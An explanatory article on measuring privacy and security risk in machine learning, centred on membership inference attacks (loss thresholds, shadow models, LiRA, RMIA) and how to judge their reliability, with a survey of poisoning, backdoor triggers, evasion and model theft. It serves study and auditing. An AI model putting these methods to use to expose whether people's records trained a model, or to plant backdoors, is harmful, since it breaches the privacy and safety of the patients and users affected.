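# Measuring security and privacy risk in machine learning

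## What security and privacy risk mean for a learning system

A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its outputs fit the examples. This dependence on data makes the model vulnerable to attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker can tamper with the training examples, craft inputs that exploit the patterns the model has learned, or use the finished model to infer information about the people whose records it was trained on. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies such attacks by whether they compromise the availability of the service, the integrity of its answers, or privacy.

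The same catalogue explains why so much of the field is measurement. Cryptographers can often prove that an algorithm is secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Engineers therefore mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack can defeat them.

A clinic might train a diagnosis model on 10,000 patient records and offer it through an online interface, where a user enters symptoms and test results and gets back a diagnosis with a probability. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a privacy risk in a similar service. Alice, a former patient at a cancer centre, applies for a job at Bob's company. Bob enters her health details into the centre's prediction service and, without accessing the patient database, concludes from the output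 that she was a patient there. He then hires someone with lower expected healthcare costs.

### Loss, confidence and overfitting

Bob's trick works because models tend to treat the records they trained on differently from new ones. The probability a model attaches to a diagnosis is its confidence. Loss measures how wrong a prediction was, and training means reducing the average loss. The most common loss formula for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If a patient has pneumonia and the clinic's model gives that diagnosis a probability of 0.98, the loss is about 0.02. If the probability is 0.60, the loss is about 0.51.

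A model overfits when it does well on its training data and fails to carry that over to new data. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, measure this as the gap in accuracy between the two. If the clinic's model gets 99% of its training patients right and 85% of new patients, the gap is 14 percentage points. Memorisation concerns one record at a time, and they define it as a difference between two probabilities:

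memorisation of record *i* = P(correct label for *i*, training with *i*) − P(correct label for *i*, training without *i*)

If models trained with Alice's record diagnose her correctly 95% of the time, and models trained without it do so only 20% of the time, the score is 0.75. A score this high means that a correct diagnosis depends more on having Alice's record in the training data than on what the model learned about her disease from other patients.

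Records in the training set are called members, and all other records are non-members. *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) explains that a model's predictions tend to be more accurate and more certain for members. A membership inference attack uses this difference to guess which records were in the training set.

The clinic can measure how well such an attack works by running it against its own model. It picks 100 members and 100 non-members and runs the attack on all 200. If the attack flags 60 of the members and 10 of the non-members, its true positive rate (TPR) is 60% and its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%. A stricter threshold might flag 8 members and no non-members, for a TPR of 8% and an FPR of zero. Blind guessing flags both groups at the same rate, so the attack does better than guessing only if its TPR is higher than its FPR. The reliability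 of a single flag also depends on the prior, which is the share of members among the people the attacker is considering.

Results also vary with the attacker's access. Bob has black-box access, which means he sends queries and reads the answers. In NIST's usage, a white-box attacker also knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings, though other authors use the term for access to the parameters alone. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers assume it to see the worst case. Grey-box attackers fall in between, such as a rival clinic that knows the architecture and has similar patients.

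### From data collection to deletion

The clinic is exposed to attack before it has a model. Anyone who can write to its data sources can attempt poisoning, which means adding or altering training records so that the finished model performs badly, either overall or on cases the attacker chooses. The attacker could be a malicious employee or a partner hospital, or almost anyone if some of the data comes from the web.

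Choosing the data also creates an easily overlooked privacy risk. If the clinic uses its patients' scans to select similar images from a public pool, the selection depends on the patients. *Curation Leaks* (2026) demonstrated membership leakage from the selection scores, the selected images and the model trained on those images. The risk becomes practical when attackers can plant manipulated samples in the pool.

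During training, the potential attacker is whoever controls the process, such as a cloud contractor or the maintainer of a software library. This attacker could plant a backdoor, a special case of poisoning that ties a hidden trigger to an output the attacker wants. For example, a contractor could make the clinic's model report "healthy" for any scan with a small white square in the corner. The model would behave normally on all other scans, so an ordinary accuracy test would not catch the backdoor.

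Developers often skip most of the training by adapting a base model that somebody else built, a step known as fine-tuning. The clinic may then inherit a backdoor from the base model. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) also describes how an attacker can download the same public base model, develop attacks on it at leisure, and use them against the clinic's private version.

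Once the service is live, anyone with an account can attack it. Evasion means changing an input, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it. For example, altering a few pixels can make the model classify a scan with a tumour as clean. Model theft, which much of the literature calls model extraction, targets the model itself. *Security and Privacy of AI* (Cavallaro and De Cristofaro, 2023) distinguishes recovering the model's parameters from training a knock-off on the answers that the service returns. For a clinic that charges per query, a knock-off may do as much harm as the theft of the parameters.

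The other attacks on a live service go after the training data, and they differ in what the attacker comes away with:

- In membership inference, the attacker has a record and learns whether it was among the 10,000.
- In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a member's record, such as age and diagnosis, and infers a missing sensitive value such as HIV status.
- Property inference yields a fact about the whole dataset, for example the share of patients with an alcohol problem.
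- Reconstruction recovers the contents of records from a model or from published statistics.
- Extraction gets a generative model to output its training data in response to prompts. The clinic would face it if it also trained a language model to draft discharge letters.

Researchers have not always distinguished between types of inference attack. *SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (2022) proved that a scenario treated in the literature as a variant of membership inference is a combination of membership and property inference.

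A model that keeps learning from its users lets them influence its training after release. Microsoft's Tay chatbot learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016, and within 24 hours users had poisoned it and Microsoft took it down. Attackers have sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted doctored ransomware samples through a virus-sharing platform, and the malware checker VirusTotal then misclassified that family of ransomware. Vassilev and colleagues, who collect these cases, note that all of these attacks relied on the model being updated after release. The clinic's model is open to the same kind of attack if the clinic updates it every night with doctors' corrections.

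Then Alice asks the clinic to delete her record. Removing the row from the database is easy, but it doesn't change the parameters that training partly fitted to her record, so Bob can still run his query. Retraining the model without her record would solve the problem, but McGraw and colleagues call that expensive and often infeasible. Machine unlearning techniques try to remove a record's influence without retraining from scratch.

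| Stage | Likely attacker | Main threat | Quantity to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Employee, data supplier, web user | Poisoning; leakage through data selection | Share of records the attacker controls; loss of accuracy |
| Training | Contractor, library maintainer | Backdoor | Share of triggered inputs that give the attacker's output |
| Fine-tuning | Publisher of the base model | Inherited backdoor | The same share, after fine-tuning |
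| Deployment | Any user | Inference about the training data | TPR at a fixed FPR |
| Deployment | Any user | Evasion | Smallest input change that flips the diagnosis |
| Deployment | Any user, competitor | Model theft | Agreement between copy and original; number of queries |
| Updating | Any user who can submit data | Gradual poisoning | Accuracy on a fixed test set after each update |
| Deletion | Any user | Traces of the deleted record | Flag rate for deleted records against never-used ones |

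### Leakage, harm and risk

Strobel and Shokri distinguish direct leakage, where an outsider gets at the data itself, from indirect leakage, where a model's parameters or predictions reveal information about it. Access control and encrypted computation prevent direct leakage, but a model trained in complete secrecy can still leak indirectly.

Leakage is only what a model reveals about its particular training records beyond general patterns in the population. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour et al., 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, for whom a good model should flag possible tuberculosis. The model should not do so for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that patient's training record contained the disease.

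Strobel and Shokri frame privacy risk as a game. One model is trained on a dataset that includes Alice's record, and another on the same dataset without it. The attacker must tell which model is answering the queries. General medical knowledge about tuberculosis doesn't help, since both models can reflect it, so any success beyond chance must come from Alice's record.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attack work. In the clinic's case, it is an overfitted model behind an interface that returns exact probabilities. Harm is what happens to a person as a result of the attack, such as Alice not getting the job. Risk combines the likelihood of the harmful event with the size of the harm. NIST's definition has the same two parts, the extent of a threat and the severity of its outcome.

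An attack can succeed without harming anyone. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that generates sequences of medical codes, on about 3,000 patients from its training data. They gave the model the beginning of each record and had it generate the rest. The more of the record they supplied, the closer the output was to the real continuation. But the closest matches were short sequences of common codes, mostly routine lab tests with normal values. Ranked by similarity alone, these would be the model's worst leaks, even though a normal potassium result would not lead an employer to fire anyone. Revealing membership can be just as harmless. If the clinic serves a small island and every islander is a patient, an employer there would learn nothing new from even a perfect membership attack. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026)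 calls disclosure trivial in such cases.

Now suppose the clinic treats only HIV, and an attack identifies 0.1% of the members with no false alarms. The model leaks almost nothing on average, but the attack reveals with certainty that ten of the 10,000 patients were treated for HIV.

It can also be hard to tell whether a damaging output is leakage. Tonekaboni and colleagues removed sensitive diagnoses from the prompts and counted how often the model supplied them anyway, flagging a patient when more than 30% of the continuations did. Prompts with only details such as age and sex produced no flags, while prompts with the first 50 codes of each record produced 202 flags for mental health conditions, about 72% of them correct. Some flags of this kind reflect ordinary medical inference. One patient's record showed a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV,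 as a doctor might. Another prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls and little else, and 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse. The researchers set that case aside for further checks because the prompt contained no clear sign of the condition, though even a correct guess would not by itself prove memorisation.

### Measuring by experiment and reviewing the design

"Data-driven" has two meanings in this field. The first refers to method, where researchers run attacks on real models and count the successes. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) does this while varying the data processing, the architecture, the training algorithm and the changes made after training. It also has a separate audit mode, in which the tester can tune the attack using a list of the members, which an outsider like Bob doesn't have.

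The other meaning is about the cause. Truex and colleagues called vulnerability to membership inference data-driven because they found that it differs between datasets as well as between types of model. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that small hospital cohorts often lead to heavy memorisation and leave clinical models more exposed than models trained on millions of samples. A reassuring result from another hospital's model is therefore weak evidence about the clinic's own model.

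Security engineers also look for risks without running any attack. In an architectural risk analysis, they draw the parts of a system, trace how information moves between them, and ask what could go wrong at each part. McGraw and colleagues at the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a security research group, did this for a generic learning system with nine components, from raw data to outputs, and listed 78 risks. McGraw later reported 81 risks for large language models.

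Applying the method to the clinic raises questions that querying the interface would not, such as who can read the stored records, whether the query log accumulates patient data, and whether somebody could alter a diagnosis between the server and the doctor's screen. The choice of algorithm also affects the risk. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by looking up similar old ones, so the clinic would have to keep actual medical records on its public-facing server, where an intruder could read them directly without using membership inference.

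Reviewing a diagram of a system's components can identify a risk but cannot measure its size. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) attacked models they had trained on 10,000-record sets of retail transactions, using Google's and Amazon's cloud services with default settings. Median attack accuracy was 94% against the Google models and 74% against the Amazon models, where guessing would give 50%. The two set-ups would look much alike in a component diagram, so a reviewer could have flagged overfitting in both without being able to tell that the Google models leaked far more.

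There is no agreement on how much weight such numbers deserve. Fortune (2026) reported that even what it means to measure an AI system's security remains unsettled. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that benchmarks cannot measure security, because security belongs to the whole system, and recommends sound engineering processes instead. It cites work from UC Berkeley in which researchers obtained near-perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task. Those benchmarks test what agents can do, so the finding does not apply directly to a membership test with a known list of members. The argument about whole systems still applies, because a low TPR at the clinic's interface describes only one attack on one model, and the clinic may still have an unencrypted backup of all 10,000 records.

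## How membership inference works

Geneticists worked out the idea behind membership inference before anyone applied it to machine learning. *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed how to tell whether a given person's DNA was in a mixture from many people, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. The method compares how common certain genetic variants are in the mixture with how common they are in the general population. If the mixture is slightly closer to the person's genome than the general population is, across a very large number of positions, the person's DNA is probably in it. The same comparison works on the pooled statistics of a genetic study, without any DNA sample.

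A trained model also summarizes many records, so it can similarly reveal whether a particular record was among them. The attacker works from the model's predictions instead of variant frequencies.

### The membership game

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, define membership inference as a game between an attacker and what amounts to a referee:

1. The referee draws a training set at random from a population and trains a model on it.
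2. The referee flips a fair coin. On heads, the referee picks a record from the training set. On tails, the referee draws a fresh record from the population.
3. The attacker receives the record and access to the model, and guesses how the coin fell. The attacker also knows the size of the training set and what the population looks like.

The attacker's advantage is twice the probability of a correct guess, minus one, so blind guessing has an advantage of 0. Half the time the record is a member, and the attacker is right at a rate equal to the TPR. The other half of the time it is a non-member, and the attacker is right at a rate of 1 − FPR. This gives

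advantage = 2 × [½ × TPR + ½ × (1 − FPR)] − 1 = TPR − FPR

The attack that flagged 60% of the clinic's members and 10% of its non-members has an advantage of 0.5.

Training records and non-training records come from the same population, so an attacker cannot tell from a record alone whether it was used in training. Any advantage over random guessing has to come from the model.

In Strobel and Shokri's game, the record is fixed instead, and a coin flip can decide whether it enters the training set. Membership inference then becomes a statistical test between two hypotheses. The null hypothesis is that the referee trained the model without Alice's record, and the alternative is that the referee trained it with her record. The FPR is the rate at which the test rejects a true null hypothesis, and the TPR is the test's statistical power.

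### Why overfitting leaks membership

Yeom and colleagues prove a direct link between advantage and overfitting. Suppose the loss on a record can never exceed some number B. The attacker looks up the model's loss on the record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B, so that a larger error makes this answer more likely. Averaged over many records, the attacker gives that answer to new records at a rate of (average loss on new records)/B, and to members at a rate of (average training loss)/B. Therefore

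TPR − FPR = (1 − training loss/B) − (1 − loss on new records/B) = (loss on new records − training loss)/B

The numerator is the generalisation gap, the usual measure of overfitting.

The theorem is easiest to see with a loss of 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one, which makes B equal to 1. The attack then amounts to flagging everyone the model diagnoses correctly. If the clinic's model gets 99% of its training patients right and 85% of new ones, the TPR is 99%, the FPR is 85%, and the advantage is 0.14, which is exactly the accuracy gap. Bob would get little use out of this attack, since it also flags 85% of strangers. It does prove that a classifier with an accuracy gap leaks some membership information. (The logarithmic loss from the previous section has no upper limit, so the theorem does not cover it directly.)

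For models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, Yeom and colleagues derive a similar result by assuming that errors are normally distributed. If errors on new records have twice the standard deviation of errors on training records, their formula gives an advantage of about 0.32.

Overfitting is therefore sufficient for leakage, but it isn't necessary. The same researchers showed this by designing a sabotaged training procedure. For each patient, the procedure uses secret keys to compute extra, meaningless inputs and an arbitrary label for each, and it trains the model to return those labels. An accomplice with the keys can compute the inputs for Alice's record, query the model with them, and check whether the labels match. With 16 possible labels and five keys, all five would match by luck about once in a million tries. The model's behaviour on ordinary patients hardly changes, so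 its generalisation gap stays small while the accomplice's advantage is close to 1. The researchers trained image classifiers this way and lost very little accuracy.

The gap between training and test accuracy also does not always predict how much an honestly trained model leaks. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, found image classifiers with identical gaps, some 100 times more vulnerable than others. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, one of the Amazon models leaked less than the Google model despite having a larger gap (100% training and 50% test accuracy, against 99.9% and 66%).

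The gap between training and test accuracy is an average, so it can stay small while a model memorises a few unusual records. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because a model can be right about members and non-members equally often and still be far more confident about the members. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found that the ratio of test loss to training loss tracks attack success closely and can be large even when the accuracy gap looks small.

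### One loss threshold for everybody

The simplest practical attack flags a record when the model's loss on it falls below a fixed threshold. It takes a single query and no extra models, though the attacker needs the record's true label and some data to choose the threshold. Yeom and colleagues reported that a similarly simple attack did almost as well on image classifiers as a method from the year before that required much more computation.

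The loss threshold attack does well only on average. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. The attack could rule images out but could not confirm that any image had been in the training set, because a model has a low loss on an easy photograph whether or not it trained on it.

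### Shadow models

The more expensive method was the shadow-model attack that Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced in 2016. Instead of choosing a threshold, the attacker trains a second model to recognise members:

1. The attacker collects data resembling the target's training data and trains several shadow models on parts of it, using the same algorithm or the same cloud service as the target.
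2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it did not train on. The attacker labels the first set of outputs "in" and the second "out".
3. With these labelled outputs, the attacker trains an attack model for each class, such as one for pneumonia and another for asthma. Its input is the full list of probabilities that a model returns.
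4. The attacker queries the target with Alice's record and passes the output to the attack model for her diagnosis.

The experiments used between 10 and 100 shadow models for most datasets. One attack targeted a model that Google's service had trained on Texas hospital stays to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had undergone. For more than 20 of those procedures, over 85% of the records the attack flagged as training data had been used in training.

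An attacker without similar data can make some by querying the target. The attacker starts from a random record, changes a few features at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the target's confidence. In a test on one of the Google models trained on shopping records, using synthetic instead of real data lowered the share of flags that were correct from 93.5% to 89.6% and the share of members found from 99% to 53%. Each synthetic record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 records would have needed about 4.7 million. This method would be expensive on a service that charges per query and difficult on one that limits the number of queries.

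*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) describes follow-up work that simplified the attack, using far fewer shadow models and no attack model. This suggests that the signal comes from the predictions rather than from a sophisticated classifier. The original attack has one attack model per diagnosis, so it treats an easy pneumonia case and a difficult one alike, and adding shadow models does not fix this weakness. When Carlini and colleagues reran the original attack on CIFAR-10 with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, it identified 0.3% of members.

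### LiRA: a separate test for each record

Carlini and colleagues designed the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, to take account of how difficult each record is. To test Alice's record, the attacker trains many shadow models on random samples of similar data, half with her record (IN models) and half without it (OUT models). Each shadow model gives some probability *p* to her correct diagnosis, and the attacker converts it into a score with the logit transform:

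score = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The attacker fits one normal curve to the IN scores and another to the OUT scores. They then query the target model, convert its confidence to a score in the same way, and divide the height of the IN curve at that score by the height of the OUT curve. A ratio of 50 means the score is 50 times as likely from a model trained on Alice's record as from one trained without it. If the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold, the attacker flags her as a member.

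The attacker applies the logit transform because confidences bunch up near 1 and do not follow a normal curve. Confidences of 0.999 and 0.9999 are nearly equal, but their logit scores are 6.9 and 9.2. The transformed scores are approximately normal, so the attacker can describe each group by a mean and a standard deviation.

LiRA uses a ratio because, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test with the highest TPR at a given FPR sets a threshold on the ratio of the two likelihoods. The lemma applies to exact likelihoods, which nobody can compute for a whole neural network. LiRA uses the network's score on one record and estimates that score's distributions with and without the record in the training data, so it only approximates the best test.

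Suppose Alice's OUT scores have a mean of 2, her IN scores have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A score of 2 corresponds to a confidence of 88%, and a score of 4 to 98%. With equal standard deviations, the ratio takes a simple form, which Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, writes out:

ln(ratio) = (IN mean − OUT mean) / variance × (score − midpoint of the means) = 2 × (score − 3)

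A higher score always means a higher ratio, so the attacker can set the threshold on the score itself. Only 0.1% of a normal curve lies more than 3.09 standard deviations above its mean. For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold is therefore 2 + 3.09 = 5.09, where the ratio is about 65. The TPR is the share of the IN curve above this threshold. The threshold is 1.09 standard deviations above the IN mean, so the TPR is about 14%.

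If the means are only 0.2 apart, at 2 and 2.2, the threshold is still 5.09, now 2.89 standard deviations above the IN mean. The TPR falls to about 0.2%, barely better than the 0.1% from blind guessing. An attacker who tolerates more false alarms can put the threshold halfway between the means, which gives an advantage of 0.68 in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

A second patient, Carol, has a textbook case of pneumonia. Even models trained without her give the diagnosis with high confidence, so her OUT scores average 6 and her IN scores average 6.5, again with a standard deviation of 1. A global threshold at 5.09 would flag Carol about 82% of the time when she is not a member. Raising it to 9.09 would reduce her false alarms to 0.1%, but then the chance of catching Alice would be less than one in a million.

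LiRA avoids this problem by comparing each patient's score with her own two curves. If the target gives Alice a score of 5.5 and Carol a score of 7, a loss threshold ranks Carol as the more likely member. The likelihood ratios are about 150 for Alice and 1.5 for Carol, so LiRA ranks Alice as more likely.

Carlini and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack adds. At an FPR of 0.1% on CIFAR-10, the global loss threshold identified none of the members. A 2019 attack with a separate threshold for each image identified 1.7%. Adding the logit transform and the normal curves raised this to 5.6%, and also querying the target with shifted and mirrored copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

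Carlini and colleagues call this version of the attack online because the attacker must train new IN models for each new record. In the offline version, the attacker trains only OUT models, in advance, and measures how unusual the target's score would be for a non-member. If Alice's score is 5.09, only 0.1% of models trained without her would give her a score that high. Carlini and colleagues report that the offline TPR was at most a fifth lower than the online TPR. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, could not reproduce this with the published code and got much weaker offline results.

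The attacker does not need to know the target's exact design. When Carlini and colleagues attacked one network with shadow models of a somewhat different architecture, the true-positive rate fell only from 5% to 4%. Training the shadow models on data from a different source reduced the rate more.

### RMIA: comparison with the population

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) to work with very few shadow models, which they call reference models. RMIA changes the null hypothesis to be that some other record from the population was in the training set in place of Alice's. The attacker therefore compares Alice's record with many such records, one at a time.

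For each record, the attacker divides the target's confidence in the correct label by the average confidence of the reference models. If the target gives Alice's diagnosis a probability of 0.95 and the reference models average 0.50, her ratio is 1.9. Carol's ratio is only 1.02, because the target gives her diagnosis 0.99 and the reference models average 0.97. Alice's membership score is the share of population records for which her ratio is at least as high as theirs, or higher by some required factor γ.

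With γ set to 1, the expected false positive rate (FPR) is one minus the score threshold. If Alice matches or beats 2,495 of 2,500 population records, her score is 0.998. A threshold of 0.995, which gives an expected FPR of 0.5%, would flag her, but a threshold of 0.999 would not.

RMIA also has online and offline versions. In the online version, half of the reference models are trained on the record in question. In the offline version, none of them are, so the attacker scales up their average confidence to estimate what the average would be if models trained on the record were included.

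RMIA's gains over LiRA are largest when the attacker can train few reference models. With one reference model on CIFAR-10, Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured an AUC of 69% for RMIA and 53% for offline LiRA. (AUC is the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so guessing gives 50%.) With 254 models and both attacks online, the AUCs were almost equal, at 72.3% for RMIA and 72.0% for LiRA.

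### Costs and current standing

The table gives the budgets from the original experiments. An attacker can spend less and accept a weaker attack.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Extra models | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global loss threshold | True label, confidence, data for setting the threshold | None | 1 per record |
| Shadow-model classifier | True label, all class probabilities, similar data, the training method or the same service | Usually 10 to 100, plus one attack model per class | 1 per record; millions more if the attacker must synthesise data |
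| LiRA, online | True label, confidence, similar data, approximate training method, the records to be tested before training | 64 to 256, half of them with the record | 1 to 18 per record |
| LiRA, offline | The same, but the records can come later | 32 to 128, all without the record | 1 to 18 per record |
| RMIA | The same as LiRA, plus a pool of population records | 1 to 127 offline; up to 254 online | 1 to 18 per record, plus about 2,500 reusable queries on the pool |

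Training shadow models is the most compute-intensive part of LiRA. Carlini and colleagues took six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 256 one after another would take about 26 hours. An auditor can use the same models for every record in a dataset by arranging the training samples so that each record is in half of them. If a model takes weeks to train, most attackers and many auditors can't train hundreds of copies. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a 2025 approach that uses less compute and trains shadow models to imitate the target's outputs, though training is still its most compute-intensive step.

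*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* describes LiRA as still the attack that new methods have to beat. Researchers disagree about whether RMIA outperforms it. Zarifzadeh and colleagues, who developed RMIA, say it dominates LiRA at any budget, while Jebreel and Sánchez cite later comparisons in which LiRA performs better when the attacker has more than 128 shadow models.

Brännvall convincingly explains much of this. Both attacks are versions of the same likelihood-ratio test, at least when γ is 1, but they differ in how many quantities the attacker estimates for each record. RMIA needs one typical value, while LiRA needs two means and two standard deviations. With eight shadow models, the attacker would have to estimate each standard deviation from about four scores. (LiRA's published code avoids this by using shared values for all records when there are fewer than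 64 models.) In tests on 12 combinations of dataset and model, the simpler attacks did better with few shadow models and the more detailed ones did better with many, with the switch at around 32 to 64. Brännvall also proposes a variant, BaVarIA, which starts from the shared values and moves towards record-specific ones as evidence accumulates. It beat LiRA offline on 10 of the 12 combinations.

*A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* benchmarked attacks using only five shadow models, and a simple method did surprisingly well. The method sets a separate threshold for each class on a measure of the model's uncertainty. On CIFAR-100, an image set with 100 classes, it was right 82% of the time, compared with 75% for RMIA and 74% for LiRA. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, RMIA identified 9.4% of members, the simple method 8.9% and LiRA 2.5%.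 LiRA needs far more than five shadow models, so these results are better evidence of how attacks perform in audits with little compute than of what the strongest possible attack could do.

All of these attacks use only the model's outputs. An auditor with access to the parameters can also use its internals, although Jebreel and Sánchez report that such access has so far brought marginal gains. Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues (2026) claim a much larger gain in *LeakBoost*. Their method adjusts random noise until it produces nearly the same internal activity in the model as the image being tested, then runs an existing white-box attack on this synthetic image instead. This raised AUC from 0.53–0.62 to 0.81–0.88. The baselines were weak, with AUCs close to guessing, so the improvement does not by itself show that the method beats a LiRA attack with ample compute.

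LiRA's effectiveness also depends on the target model. Jebreel and Sánchez ran it with 256 shadow models and found it much weaker against models trained with standard precautions against overfitting. The records it flagged as members also changed considerably between training runs, though its ranking of records from most to least exposed was more stable.

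## How reliable a membership claim is

If an attack flags Alice, Bob needs to know how likely it is that she really was a patient. Many early papers on membership inference instead reported accuracy, the share of all guesses that were right. Carlini and colleagues use two imaginary attacks to show how this figure can mislead. Attack A identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everybody else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, but attack A exposes a few people with certainty, and Bob would learn almost nothing about anyone from attack B.

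### Low false positive rates

Accuracy also gives equal weight to missed members and false alarms. An attacker who wants to identify a few members with certainty can miss most members and still succeed, but false alarms make every membership claim less believable.

The AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, has a similar weakness. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR as the attacker loosens the threshold. More than half of the AUC comes from FPRs above 50%, where the attack wrongly flags more than half of all non-members. Attack A would have an AUC barely above 50%. The global loss threshold has a higher AUC, even though Carlini and colleagues found that it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%.

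They therefore recommended reporting the TPR at a fixed, very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and this has become the usual measure. Switching from accuracy to this measure can reverse the ranking of attacks. One older method was only 53.5% accurate, compared with 59.5% for the loss threshold, but it found more members at low FPRs. A single point on the curve can be unstable, so Kravchik Taub and colleagues also report a partial AUC, which covers only the low-FPR end.

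### Precision and the prior

The TPR and FPR still don't answer Bob's question, because the answer also depends on how many of the people he might check are members. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, takes this into account. With π as the prior,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose Bob has a list of 100,000 people that includes all 10,000 of the clinic's members, and his attack has a TPR of 2% and an FPR of 0.1%. It flags 200 members and wrongly flags 90 of the 90,000 non-members, so its precision is 200/290, or 69%. The same attack would have a precision of 95% if half the people on the list were members, and 17% if only 1% were.

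A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 20 here, so Alice's odds go from 1:9 to 20:9. To reach 95% precision with the same TPR, Bob would need an FPR of about 0.012% at a prior of 10%, and about 0.001% at a prior of 1%. This is why researchers test FPRs that look far too strict.

*Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed precision as a measure of leakage when members and non-members are not equally likely. In one example, there are 100 non-members for every member, and an attack has a TPR of about 99% and an FPR of 1%. Its advantage is 0.98, close to the maximum, but only about half of the records it flags are members.

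They consider low priors more realistic. In an epidemic, for example, the members might be the patients admitted to one hospital and the non-members the rest of the city. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the attacker knows that somebody took part in one of two medical studies but not which one, so the prior is close to 50%. Carlini and colleagues prefer to leave the prior out because it is often unknown. The two approaches are compatible because readers can calculate the precision for their own prior from a published TPR and FPR.

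An attack can still have high precision when the prior is low. Jayaraman and colleagues built an attack that adds a little random noise to a record 100 times and counts how often the model's loss goes up. Training tends to leave members near a low point of the loss, so most small changes to them raise it. They combined this count with upper and lower limits on the loss. With ten non-members per member, the attack's best precision averaged 97.5% on shopping records and 93% on news articles. The models were badly overfitted, though. The shopping model classified all of its training records correctly, but only 71% of new ones.

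### LiRA against better-trained models

Jebreel and Sánchez suspected that earlier tests of LiRA had been too favourable to the attack. Those tests often used overconfident models, set thresholds with the target's own membership labels, assumed a 50% prior probability of membership, and didn't check whether a second run would flag the same records. The researchers changed all four conditions together.

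They trained 256 shadow models for each set-up, with every record in the training data of exactly half of them, and used each model once as the target. The four datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs, and a set of about 197,000 shopping records. The baseline used the training recipe from the original LiRA experiments, which already included mild precautions against overfitting.

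A second recipe limited overfitting more strongly by altering the training images in more ways, such as pasting parts of one image into another, and by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In most cases it also used stronger weight decay, which discourages large parameters. A third recipe added transfer learning by fine-tuning a model already trained on a large public image collection. The table shows results for the online version of LiRA, with thresholds still set on the target's own labels.

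| Dataset | Baseline | Stronger limits on overfitting | The same, with transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TPR 10.3%, test accuracy 93.6% | TPR 2.7%, test accuracy 94.1% | TPR 0.5%, test accuracy 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | TPR 15.8%, test accuracy 69.3% | TPR 3.1%, test accuracy 68.2% | TPR 2.4%, test accuracy 83.6% |
| Traffic signs | TPR 0.3%, test accuracy 98.7% | Not reported | TPR 0.1%, test accuracy 98.9% |
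| Shopping records | TPR 4.5%, test accuracy 94.9% | TPR 0.8%, test accuracy 93.2% | Not tested |

*TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.*

On CIFAR-10, the better-protected models were also more accurate. But without transfer learning, the stronger limits lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-100 and nearly two on the shopping records, so Jebreel and Sánchez slightly overstate their results when they conclude that the protection doesn't reduce accuracy. The transfer-learning models also had a different architecture from the others. That probably doesn't explain the drop in leakage, because leakage fell more than tenfold in a separate comparison that kept the architecture fixed.

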